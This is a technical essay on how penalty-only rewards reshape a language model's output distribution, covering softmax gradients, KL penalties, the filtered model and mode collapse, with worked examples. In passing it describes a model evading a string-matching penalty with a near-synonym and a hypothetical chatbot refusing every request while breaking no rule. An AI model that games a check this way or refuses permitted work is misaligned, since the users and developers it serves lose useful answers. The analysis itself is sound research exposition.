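# What Models Converge Toward When Reward Only Penalises

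## Rewards that say only what not to do

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring rule turns the response into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Often the reward measures quality, so a clear answer scores higher than a muddled one, but it can also only penalise a specific fault. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to stop opening its answers with "Great question!" might fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a little further, with a reward of −1 for every response that contains the phrase and 0 for every other response.

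If the training works, the phrase disappears. But probabilities sum to one, so the probability that the phrase used to have must go to other openings, and the reward contains no information about which. The chatbot earns exactly 0 whether it goes straight to the answer, varies its openings, greets every user with one new stock sentence, or switches to "Good question!", which is not what the developer intended.

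### How a reward changes a model

The model in training is called the *policy*. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The *reference model* is the model as it was before this training, usually kept as a frozen copy. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the standard setup treats the whole response as a single action with a single reward (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine.

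To choose among options, the network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In a simplified example, the chatbot has only three ways to open an answer, and something lowers the logit of the first from 2 to 0.

| Opening | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
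|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.21 |
| "Good question!" | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Straight to the answer | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 |

Changing one logit changed all three probabilities. The probabilities of the other two openings both grew by a factor of about 2.35, so "Good question!" gained more because it started higher. In a real network the options share parameters, so a training step seldom moves only one logit.

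Policy-gradient methods find out which way to push by sampling. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x, the scoring rule returns r(x, y), and the algorithm shifts the parameters θ in the direction that makes y more likely, multiplied by the reward. On average these shifts follow the gradient of the expected reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability the policy assigns to response y given x. A reward of −1 reverses the update and makes the response less likely. A reward of 0 produces no update.

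Most algorithms, however, first subtract a *baseline* from the reward, often the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. The result is the *advantage*. Suppose two of eight sampled responses contain "Great question!" and receive a reward of −1, while the other six receive 0. The average reward is −0.25, so those two have an advantage of −0.75 and the other six have +0.25. The algorithm then raises the probability of the six responses only because they lack the phrase. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against mistaking the baseline for a penalty or an extra reward. The sign of the advantage determines whether a response becomes more or less likely. Algorithms subtract the baseline to make the updates less noisy, and doing so doesn't change the average update. The average stays the same because probabilities sum to one, so a uniform push on every response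 cancels out when weighted by how often the policy produces each one.

### Staying close, and staying varied

Nothing so far keeps the policy near its starting point. Many recipes therefore add a *KL penalty*, and the objective becomes

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policy π and the reference model π_ref agree, and large when the policy puts much probability on responses to which the reference model gave little. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. The KL penalty applies to any movement away from the reference model, whether or not it involves the forbidden phrase.

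In the example with three openings, lowering that one logit raises the expected reward from −0.665 to −0.212, a gain of about 0.45, and moves the policy a KL divergence of 0.43 nats from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.04, so the change is well worth making. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.43, which cancels nearly the whole gain.

Developers have several reasons to accept this drawback. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) lists preventing drift away from natural language, exploitation of flaws in the reward, and forgetting of earlier skills. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) adds a reason that matters more here: keeping the policy close to the reference model is meant to keep responses diverse and prevent *mode collapse*, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few responses although others are equally acceptable.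 However, Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models switch the KL penalty off entirely.

*Entropy* is the usual measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. In the example it rises from 1.20 bits to 1.41 after the push, because the three openings are now closer to equally likely. If "Great question!" vanished and the other two kept their original proportions, entropy would be 0.84 bits. If all the probability went to "Good question!", it would be 0. So a drop in entropy does not by itself prove that the permitted answers have lost variety, because some of the drop may come from the forbidden answer disappearing.

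On tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers often use *pass@k* instead, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Imagine two models that both have a pass@1 of 20%. One has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so its pass@10 is 89%. The other gives the same answer to a problem every time and is right on a fifth of the problems, so its pass@10 is still 20%. Measuring pass@k at large k therefore reveals a loss of useful variety that pass@1 does not show.

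### The minus sign is not what matters

A *penalty-only reward* gives a negative score to a forbidden behaviour and the same score, usually zero, to everything else. With a baseline of zero, r(x, y) = −c when response y to prompt x shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, where c > 0. A behaviour counts as forbidden only if the scoring rule detects it. A rule that searches for the string "Great question!" gives "Good question!" the same reward as a plain answer.

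Such rewards would be just as peculiar if none of them were negative. Adding 1 to every reward in the example gives 0 for the phrase and 1 for its absence. This raises every policy's expected reward by exactly 1 and leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so the same policy is still best. Rafailov and colleagues state the general rule that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Multiplying the rewards, however, can change the optimal policy, since a penalty of −10 instead of −1 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten.

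The important property of a penalty-only reward is that it gives every permitted response the same score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses rewards of 1 for valid and 0 for invalid responses, which are penalty-only rewards plus a constant. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same valid response scores as well as one that keeps the full range of valid responses. A KL penalty breaks the tie, in principle in favour of the *filtered model*, which is the reference model conditioned on not showing the forbidden behaviour. The useful distinction is therefore between flat and graded rewards. A reward of 0.9 for a clear answer and 0.4 for a muddled one at least directs the probability taken from forbidden responses towards clear answers. Subtracting one point for using a phrase and adding one point for avoiding it are both flat rewards, so neither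 favours any permitted response over another.

The equivalence holds for a single response, but not for tasks of many steps where the model can influence how long the task lasts. In those tasks, a constant added at each step accumulates, so the sign of the reward matters.

A −1/0 reward and a 1/0 reward have the same optimum and the same average update, but real training uses a finite number of samples. Without a baseline, the −1/0 reward pushes down the offending responses that are sampled and leaves the others alone, whereas the 1/0 reward pushes up the permitted responses that happen to be sampled and leaves the offenders alone. These differences can compound, because a response that has just become more likely is more likely to be sampled again. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) prove that, in a choice between two actions worth 1 and 0, one variant of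 policy gradient with a baseline fixed below zero has a positive probability of picking the worse action for ever. Every action it samples has a positive advantage, so the policy commits early to what it has tried. A higher baseline gives more of the sampled actions a negative advantage and keeps entropy up for longer.

Subtracting the group's average reward removes the difference between the two scales, so the advantages in the example of eight responses are −0.75 and +0.25 on either one. If an algorithm doesn't subtract this average, the choice of scale can matter in practice. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports that it did in language-model training, although such shifts make almost no difference in classical bandit theory.

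### Three practices called "negative" training

The literature uses the word "negative" for methods that have little in common mechanically. An *on-policy penalty* applies to responses that the current policy has itself just sampled. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, define a pure version, negative sample reinforcement: the model attempts a problem, a checker marks the attempts, and the algorithm updates only on the wrong ones, making each less likely. Such a penalty has a natural stopping point. Once the model no longer makes the mistake, there are no bad samples left to push down. (Lambert notes that papers on preference training often stretch "on-policy" to cover responses from an earlier version of the model. The stopping point depends on the strict sense.)

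A *fixed-example penalty* is a loss that lowers the probability of given texts, whether or not the policy still produces them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, partly works this way. It trains on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and its loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Other methods use only rejected responses. Negative preference optimisation, for instance, makes a model "unlearn" texts by treating them as rejected responses. Since the texts come from a stored dataset, training does not stop when the behaviour is absent from the model's own output.

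A prohibition can also be a written instruction. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a problem that the company addressed both in training and in a prompt. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit largely to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score responses with creature words higher. It removed the reward and filtered the words out of training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so for Codex, its coding agent, the company added an instruction to the developer prompt, the text placed before every user's request. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also forbids gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which covers the obvious substitutes. Unlike a penalty the model has already been trained on, the instruction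 doesn't change the model's parameters and can be switched off. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines.

Written rules can also affect a model's parameters indirectly. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own drafts against a list of principles, and is then trained on the results. This may be why it is easy to group such different methods together, as *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) does. The position paper treats negative sample reinforcement, fixed-example methods and Constitutional AI all as evidence that prohibitions, unlike preferences, are discrete and checkable, and that each added prohibition shrinks the space of allowed responses until nearly anything left in it is acceptable. Cheng exempts helpfulness, creativity and tone, which may be hard to specify through prohibitions.

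Even for the rest, the argument is about which responses remain allowed, but a model is a probability distribution over responses. Prohibiting more responses does not determine how the model distributes probability among those still allowed. For example, a chatbot that gives the same polite refusal to every request breaks none of the prohibitions on Cheng's list, which include writing malware and fabricating citations.

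A full explanation of a prohibition's effects must therefore cover both which alternative gains the probability that the forbidden behaviour loses and whether the permitted alternatives stay varied. These can vary independently. A chatbot may move mostly to "Good question!" and still use a dozen other openings, or it may settle on a plain and perfectly good opening and never use another.

The result also depends on the kind of prohibition. An on-policy penalty applies to what the model currently writes, so it fades as the model stops producing the penalised text. A penalty on fixed examples can keep lowering the probability of a text long after the model has stopped writing it, which also changes the probabilities of everything else. A prohibition in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect depends on how earlier training taught the model to respond to such instructions.

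## What a penalty-only objective asks for, and why a model may not reach it

With a KL penalty, a few lines of algebra give the exact probability that the best possible policy assigns to each response when one response is forbidden. But actual training may stop at a different policy.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

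Both sums weight each response by π(y), so they combine into one. The reward r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), which gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. The only obstacle is that the bracketed values don't sum to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

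π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the one best policy. To get π*, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale the products to sum to one. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) identify this result, which is far older than language models, with the Gibbs variational principle, and describe training on a pass/fail reward as a filter.

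If the penalty is c, the formula multiplies the probability of each forbidden response by exp(−c/β), which is less than one, and that of each permitted response by exp(0), which is one. Rescaling then raises every probability by the same factor, so any two permitted responses keep the ratio they had in the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities equals its value in the reference model plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. Permitted responses have the same reward, so β drops out when they are compared. Changing the strength of the tie to the reference model therefore changes the total probability of the permitted responses but not how it is divided among them.

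The share that stays on forbidden responses depends on β and on where the reference model started. Let P be the reference model's total probability of complying and F = 1 − P its probability of violating the rule. At the optimum, the probability of a violation is

F · exp(−c/β) / ( P + F · exp(−c/β) )

The odds of complying rise by a factor of exp(c/β), whatever they were before. Dymetman points out that this makes β a poor way to state a goal, because the β needed to reach a given compliance rate depends on the reference model. With a reward difference c of 1, reaching 90% compliance takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference model complies 10% of the time and 0.45 if it complies half the time. A reference model that already complies 90% of the time needs no training. Dymetman suggests choosing the target rate first and working out β from that.

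As β falls towards zero, the probability of a violation also falls to zero, and the probability of each permitted response y approaches π_ref(y)/P. This limit is the filtered model. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) points out that the optimum stays close to the starting model even in this limit. However small β gets, the optimum still weights permitted responses by their old probabilities rather than making them equally likely.

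### Why the runner-up takes over

Suppose the reference model gives 60% of its probability to the forbidden response and 30%, 6% and 4% to three permitted ones, A, B and C. With a penalty of 1, the best policies are:

| β | Forbidden | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 48.3% | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 16.9% | 62.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 74.3% | 14.9% | 9.9% |
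| Towards 0 (filtered model) | 0% | 75% | 15% | 10% |

A user who sampled ten responses before training would typically have seen the forbidden one six times and A three times. After perfect training, the same user would typically see A seven or eight times. The penalty has removed the forbidden response and made A, B and C each 2.5 times as likely. A is now the most common response because it was already the most likely of the three, though it can look as if the penalty taught the model a new habit.

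If A is "Good question!", the developer who penalised "Great question!" has good reason to be unhappy with the result, even though nothing went wrong in training. A, B and C all received the same reward, and the KL penalty kept them in their old proportions, so neither more training nor a larger penalty on "Great question!" would help.

The outcome looks quite different when the alternatives start out equally likely. If the forbidden response again has 60% but the other 40% is divided equally among forty responses, the filtered model raises each of them from 1% to 2.5%. Ten samples would then contain about nine different responses, and nobody would look for a new habit. The change is also harder to notice when the forbidden response was rare. Removing a response that had only 1% of the probability raises the probability of every other response by about a hundredth of its former value.

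The same arithmetic applies to kinds of response. "A" might stand for several hundred wordings of the same compliment, each rare. If the scoring rule penalises none of them, their combined share grows by the same factor as that of any other permitted response. If it penalises half of them, that half is removed before the rest are rescaled.

Rejection sampling draws from the filtered model without any training. It samples responses from the reference model until one follows the rule, which takes 2.5 draws on average in the example. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that this procedure produces the fully compliant distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model it samples from. It also provides a benchmark for a trained model. If rejection sampling gives A 75% of the time, the runner-up effect fully explains a trained chatbot that also gives A 75% of the time,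 but not one that gives A 99% of the time.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting a loss of diversity as collapse only when it occurs among the successful responses. The paper measures this diversity with an effective number of modes, which is e raised to the power of the entropy, in nats, of the distribution over distinct successful solutions. For A, B and C this number is about 2.1 in both the reference model and the filtered model, whereas it would be 1 if only A were left.

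Why is the filtered model the closest? For any policy q that never breaks the rule, its divergence from the reference model splits into two parts:

KL(q ‖ π_ref) = KL(q ‖ filtered model) + log(1/P)

The second part is the minimum divergence for any policy that complies, and the first is zero only for the filtered model itself. In the example, the minimum is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of 1.20, and one that always answers C has 3.22. A policy that gives A, B and C a third each has 1.31, which is higher than the policy that always answers A. So a small KL divergence from the reference model doesn't show that a policy's answers are varied. When the reference model makes one alternative much more likely than the others, always giving that answer can be a smaller change than giving all the alternatives equally often.

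This is why researchers who agree on the formula disagree about whether the filtered model is a good target. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, treat it as the ideal for training on problems with checkable answers, because it removes the incorrect answers and keeps all of the original model's variety among the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a policy is properly diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, 75/15/10 is already lopsided, and they think diversity is lost because the stated problem is solved correctly. They also note that lowering β never makes a rare permitted response more likely relative to a common one.

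Which of these standards to choose depends on how much one trusts the reference model. Its preferences among proofs may reflect which lines of argument tend to work, so keeping them makes sense. But its preference for "Good question!" over a direct answer comes from the habit the developer was trying to break, so the filter preserves the part of the distribution that most needed changing.

### With no KL penalty, every compliant policy scores the same

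Setting β to zero removes the tie-break between compliant policies. In the example, the filtered model scores 0, and so does every other policy that gives only A, B or C, including one that always gives A and one that always gives C.

A very small β restores a unique answer in theory but helps little in practice. The filtered model scores higher than the always-A policy by β times the difference in their divergences, or about 0.29β. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the advantage is about 0.0003. A policy would lose as much by breaking the rule one more time in every 3,500 responses. A difference that small can't be distinguished from sampling noise over a few hundred responses.

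On the flat part of the objective, the end point depends on the starting point and the training algorithm. In an optimistic account, Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training stays close to its starting point even without a KL penalty, since it only reweights responses that the model already produces. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient with a pass/fail reward converges to the compliant policy closest to the starting model. If the model can represent the filtered model, it would end up there with β at zero.

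Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues support the general tendency. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, it kept more of its older abilities than models trained on fixed example answers. In a smaller test, they used reinforcement learning to train a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, which is close to a penalty-only reward because several answers are equally acceptable. This network also stayed relatively near its starting point. But when they worked out the closest fully correct distribution by hand and trained a network directly on labels drawn from it, that network forgot even less. So reinforcement learning had come close to the filtered model but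 had not reached it.

The proof also requires the set of possible policies to be convex, meaning that the model can represent the average of any two policies it can represent. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this. The experiments measured forgetting and distance from the start, neither of which rules out a collapse onto A.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, measured variety directly and found that, without a KL penalty, it kept shrinking even after the model had stopped making errors on its training pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer to write a path between two points in a network of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for any valid path and 0 for an invalid one. Most pairs of points had many valid paths. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of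 different correct paths it produced in 100 attempts then continued to fall. By the end, it wrote only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs had started to drop. A KL penalty kept the paths varied but somewhat lowered training accuracy.

However, the decline after perfect accuracy depends on the scale of the reward. Wang and colleagues gave valid paths a reward of 1 and invalid paths 0, without a baseline, so the valid paths that the model sampled kept becoming more likely even after it stopped making mistakes. If valid paths instead get 0 and invalid paths −1, a model that writes only valid paths gets no updates. A penalty-only reward can therefore narrow the range of permitted responses a model gives only while some of its sampled responses still break the rule.

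Another reason to expect departures from the filter is that the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. The model answered 64 multiplication problems, such as 7 × 8, and a faulty checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each. Both answers earned the same reward, so a perfect filter would have left the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

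Wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted answers at the start, and whether that share rose or fell depended on the other problems. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose by about 60 percentage points. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters.

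This happens because the problems share the same weights, so training that makes an answer less likely on one problem also makes it less likely on others. A wrong answer that was acceptable on one problem and rejected on the remaining 63 therefore became less likely even where it was acceptable. By the same logic, a response that is permitted on one prompt can end up less likely than another permitted response because it is penalised on other prompts. The reference model's second most likely response is therefore only a first guess at which response will be most likely after training.

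### Dymetman's argument for collapse

With a small β, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is nearly the filtered model. Dymetman argues that reducing β can nevertheless concentrate the policy on very few responses. The argument combines an exact result about the objective with less formal observations about language models.

Training can only produce policies that a given model can represent. The reference model is one of these policies, but the filtered model may not be. Language models write from left to right, so to match the filtered model they must estimate, at every token, how likely each continuation is to break the rule later.

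Suppose the forbidden response in the example is "Great question!" and B also begins with "Great", while A and C don't. The reference model then starts with "Great" 66% of the time. The filtered model does so only 15% of the time, even though the word is allowed, because most of the reference model's responses that start with "Great" are forbidden. A model that kept the reference model's first-token probabilities and only learned never to write "question" after "Great" would produce B 66% of the time instead of 15%.

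Looking one token ahead is easy enough, but looking hundreds ahead is harder. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple rules, no standard left-to-right model can match the filtered version of another. Researchers suspect the same is true even of a rule about whether a text contains a particular word.

A single response, by contrast, is very easy to represent, because the model only has to put nearly all its probability on one token at each position. If that response is permitted, the policy complies almost perfectly without having to coordinate choices across many branches.

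The difference in the objective between two policies is their difference in expected reward plus β times their difference in closeness to the reference model, so closeness counts less when β is smaller. In the 60/30/6/4 example, suppose the model can't represent the filtered model exactly. The best varied policy it can represent gives A, B and C in the right proportions but still produces the forbidden response 5% of the time. This policy diverges from the reference model by 0.70 nats, compared with 1.20 for always answering A.

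| β | Score of the varied policy with 5% violations | Score of always answering A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.120 | −0.120 |
| 0.01 | −0.057 | −0.012 |

The varied policy scores higher than the repetitive one only when β is above about 0.1. A developer who lowers β below that to remove the last violations would make a policy with no variety the better choice. Kruszewski and colleagues describe the same pressure in terms of the gradient, which the reward increasingly dominates as β shrinks, until at zero nothing remains to protect diversity.

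If varied policies always leave some violations and repetitive ones don't, training at a small β should concentrate the policy on a few responses. Dymetman presents this as a "qualitative prediction", not a formal guarantee, and the caution is justified because the argument needs a real conflict between variety and compliance. If the rule bans one opening phrase, a large language model can probably keep nearly all its variety and still violate the rule less than once in a thousand responses. A repetitive policy would then have hardly any advantage in compliance, and the KL penalty could outweigh it. The conflict is more plausible for rules that connect distant parts of a text, such as a ban on contradicting an earlier statement.

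Dymetman's experiment uses a tiny version of such a rule. The texts are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, and the reference model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The model in training is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It has no access to the first token when it chooses the last, so it can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman computed every probability and gradient exactly, so sampling noise can't explain the results.

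The results for different values of β show a steady concentration. Entropy here is in nats, and the filtered model's entropy is about 2.0.

| 1/β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 has 37%; the rest spreads over many others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 has 63%, 111 has 20%, 222 has 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 has 97% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 has 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 has 99.6% |

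At 1/β = 5, three sequences hold 97% of the probability, and at 1/β = 10 one sequence does. The filtered model gives the other six valid sequences about 49% of the probability, but they have almost none at 1/β = 5. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models and found the same overall pattern. At 1/β = 50, the runs averaged 99.6% compliance and an entropy of 0.23, and the variation between them suggests that some kept slightly more variety than others.

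The drop from nine sequences to three comes from the model's limits. A bigram model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can match the first token every time only if each middle token always follows the same first token. With three possible middle tokens, that allows at most three sequences. No value of β can give this model both full compliance and the variety of the filtered model.

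The last stage of the collapse, from three sequences to one, went against the objective. A bigram model can come arbitrarily close to a policy that repeats its first token, and this policy can keep 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions. It complies as well as 000 alone and is closer to the reference model, so by the formula for J it scores higher at every β above zero. Gradient ascent, starting from the reference model and running for 8,000 steps, therefore ended at a worse policy than the model could have represented.

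Dymetman emphasises that other bigram policies come much closer to the filtered model. Measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, the trained policy ends up 0.67 away, while the closest bigram policy Dymetman could find is 0.37 away. But a closer match can mean breaking the rule more often. Another comparison policy, which minimises the KL divergence measured from the filtered model's side, satisfies the rule only about 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. A developer who wants the prohibition to work would be unlikely to accept that, so a model too simple to follow the rule in many ways has to lose some variety to obey it.

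Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to large language models. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual view that reverse KL, the direction of the divergence used in this objective, causes concentration holds only for restrictive families of distributions. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks must settle on one, but a flexible model can reproduce both. They consider large language models flexible and look for the cause of lost diversity in the target distribution rather than in the model's inability to match it.

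With a penalty-only reward, a sufficiently flexible model would then approach the filtered model after all. Comparison with rejection sampling could settle this case by case, since a model that merely matches its target should be no narrower than the filtered reference model. Dymetman reports one result that counts against relying on flexibility alone. When the model in training could look back at both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model exactly, yet gradient training from the reference model still collapsed at small β. Early in training, the strong pull towards compliance made one sequence dominate the policy before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, with the same reward and the same kind of model.

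## Where the removed probability goes in each training step

The kind of early lead that misdirected training in Dymetman's last experiment also arises in a model with just four possible responses and a separate logit for each. We can work out this model's entire training by hand, and the cause turns out to be how the softmax function converts logits into probabilities.

### The gradient favours the leader

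In the earlier example, the forbidden response F has 60% of the probability and the permitted responses A, B and C have 30%, 6% and 4%. The reward is −1 for F and 0 for the others, with no KL penalty, so the expected reward is −p_F.

Raising the logit of a response with probability p raises that probability at the rate p(1 − p). It lowers every other probability at a rate equal to the product of the two probabilities involved. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore:

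for F: −p_F · (1 − p_F)

for each permitted response i: p_i · p_F

That gives −0.24 for F, +0.18 for A, +0.036 for B and +0.024 for C. The four changes add up to zero.

The reward treats A, B and C alike but moves their logits by different amounts. Raising a permitted logit helps only by taking probability from F, and a given rise in A's logit takes five times as much from F as the same rise in B's. The gradient points in the direction that lowers p_F fastest, so it raises A's logit five times as much as B's.

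Zhu and colleagues derive the same pattern for the individual tokens of a wrong answer, and describe it as a redistribution guided by the model's prior beliefs. This correctly describes which alternatives gain most, but could be misread as saying that every permitted probability is multiplied by the same factor, as in the filtered model. That would require equal rises in the permitted logits, but here they rise in proportion to probability, which widens the gaps. After one step of size 1, F has 50.5%, A 38.4%, B 6.7% and C 4.4%. All three permitted responses have gained, but A is now 5.8 times as likely as B, up from 5.

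The formula also shows that a penalty works slowly on outputs the model is nearly certain to give. If the model gives F 99% of the time, F's logit falls by only 0.0099 per step, compared with 0.24 at 60%. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a wrong answer contains many ordinary words that the model was nearly certain to write at that point, and the penalty barely lowers their probability. The drawback is that a bad habit the model nearly always shows is also hard to remove.

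### Following the path to the end

One step widens A's lead only a little. To find out what many small steps do, let w_i be the exponential of response i's logit, so that p_i = w_i / Z, where Z is the sum of all the w's. A permitted logit rises at the rate p_i · p_F, so w_i grows at the rate w_i² · p_F / Z. Its reciprocal then changes at the rate

d(1/w_i)/dt = −p_F / Z

The right-hand side is the same for every permitted response, so the reciprocals 1/w_A, 1/w_B and 1/w_C all fall at the same rate, and the difference between any two of them stays constant. The product of all four w's also stays constant, because the changes in the logits add up to zero, and together these constants determine the whole path.

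If Z is 1 at the start, the w's equal the probabilities, and their reciprocals are 3.33 for A, 16.67 for B and 25 for C. As A's reciprocal falls towards zero, w_A and A's logit grow without limit. Over the same period, B's reciprocal falls only to 13.33 and C's to 21.67, so B's logit can rise by at most 0.22 and C's by at most 0.14, however long training continues.

| F | A | B | C | A if permitted responses kept their proportions | Entropy (bits) |
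|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 6% | 4% | 30% | 1.39 |
| 40% | 48.4% | 7.0% | 4.6% | 45% | 1.51 |
| 20% | 69.2% | 6.6% | 4.2% | 60% | 1.28 |
| 10% | 81.3% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 67.5% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 95.8% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 74.3% | 0.32 |

By the time violations have fallen to 1%, A has about 96% of the probability, compared with 75% in the filtered model. B and C gain slightly at first, so a developer who looked only at the early steps would see every permitted response becoming more common. But B and C end up with far less than they had before training, even though the reward never penalised them.

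Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Rate or Fate?* for a widely used family of algorithms that compare each response with others in its group. Among equally rewarded responses, the one with the highest initial probability eventually ends up with all the probability, unless there is an exact tie. They call this "winner takes it all". It can take a long time, because the push on A's logit is p_A · p_F, which shrinks as violations become rare. A run that stops at 1% violations leaves B and C with about 3% between them.

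Exactly tied responses stay tied because the difference between their reciprocals remains zero. If forty permitted responses start at 1% each, they all rise together towards 2.5%, as in the filtered model. A near-tie is less stable. If F starts at 60% and two permitted responses start at 21% and 19%, those two have about 62% and 37% when F reaches 1%. They would have 52% and 47% if they had kept their original proportions.

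This limits the optimistic convergence result of Shenfeld and colleagues. The four-response model can represent the filtered model, but small ordinary gradient steps still lead away from it.

### A different kind of step would keep the proportions

Much of this comes from how gradient ascent measures the size of a step. The ordinary gradient is the direction in which a small change in the logits raises the reward most. The *natural gradient* instead measures the size of the change in the distribution, using KL divergence. In a softmax with one logit per response, the natural gradient changes each logit by that response's reward minus the average reward. The average is −0.6 here, so F's logit falls by 0.4 and the logits of A, B and C all rise by 0.6, which leaves the ratios among their probabilities unchanged.

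One natural-gradient step of size 1 gives exactly the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1. Two steps give the best policy for β = 0.5, five steps give the best policy for β = 0.2, and further steps approach the filtered model. With the same reward, model and starting point, training therefore gives A a probability of either 96% or 75%, depending only on the geometry of the step.

Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection. In the replicator equation, the standard equation for selection, a type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average, so two equally fit types keep their ratio. The natural gradient behaves the same way. But in the equation that Rad and colleagues derive for the share of bad responses, the factor p(1 − p) is squared, while in the replicator equation it is not. An ordinary gradient step on logits weights each change by the response's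 own probability a second time, so the most probable response gains on equally fit ones.

Computing an exact natural gradient for a large language model would require inverting a matrix with billions of rows, so developers use steps that take less computation.

### What the four-response model leaves out

The calculation assumes that every response has its own independent logit, that there is no KL penalty, and that each step follows the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from samples.

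The first assumption is less artificial than it looks, at least for a single prompt and a single token. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a feature vector, which summarises the text so far, by a final weight matrix. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) studies the case where training changes only that matrix. The logits for that text then move as if they were independent, with the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector.

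The assumption fails across different prompts, as in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. How much a training step on one prompt changes the logits for another depends partly on how similar the model's internal gradients are for the two texts. Ren usually tracks only the overall size of this similarity, but acknowledges that the full similarity matrix can also change the direction in which the logits move.

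Adding a KL penalty creates a force in the opposite direction, but often a weak one. It changes the logit of response i by

−β · p_i · ( log(p_i / π_ref(i)) − KL )

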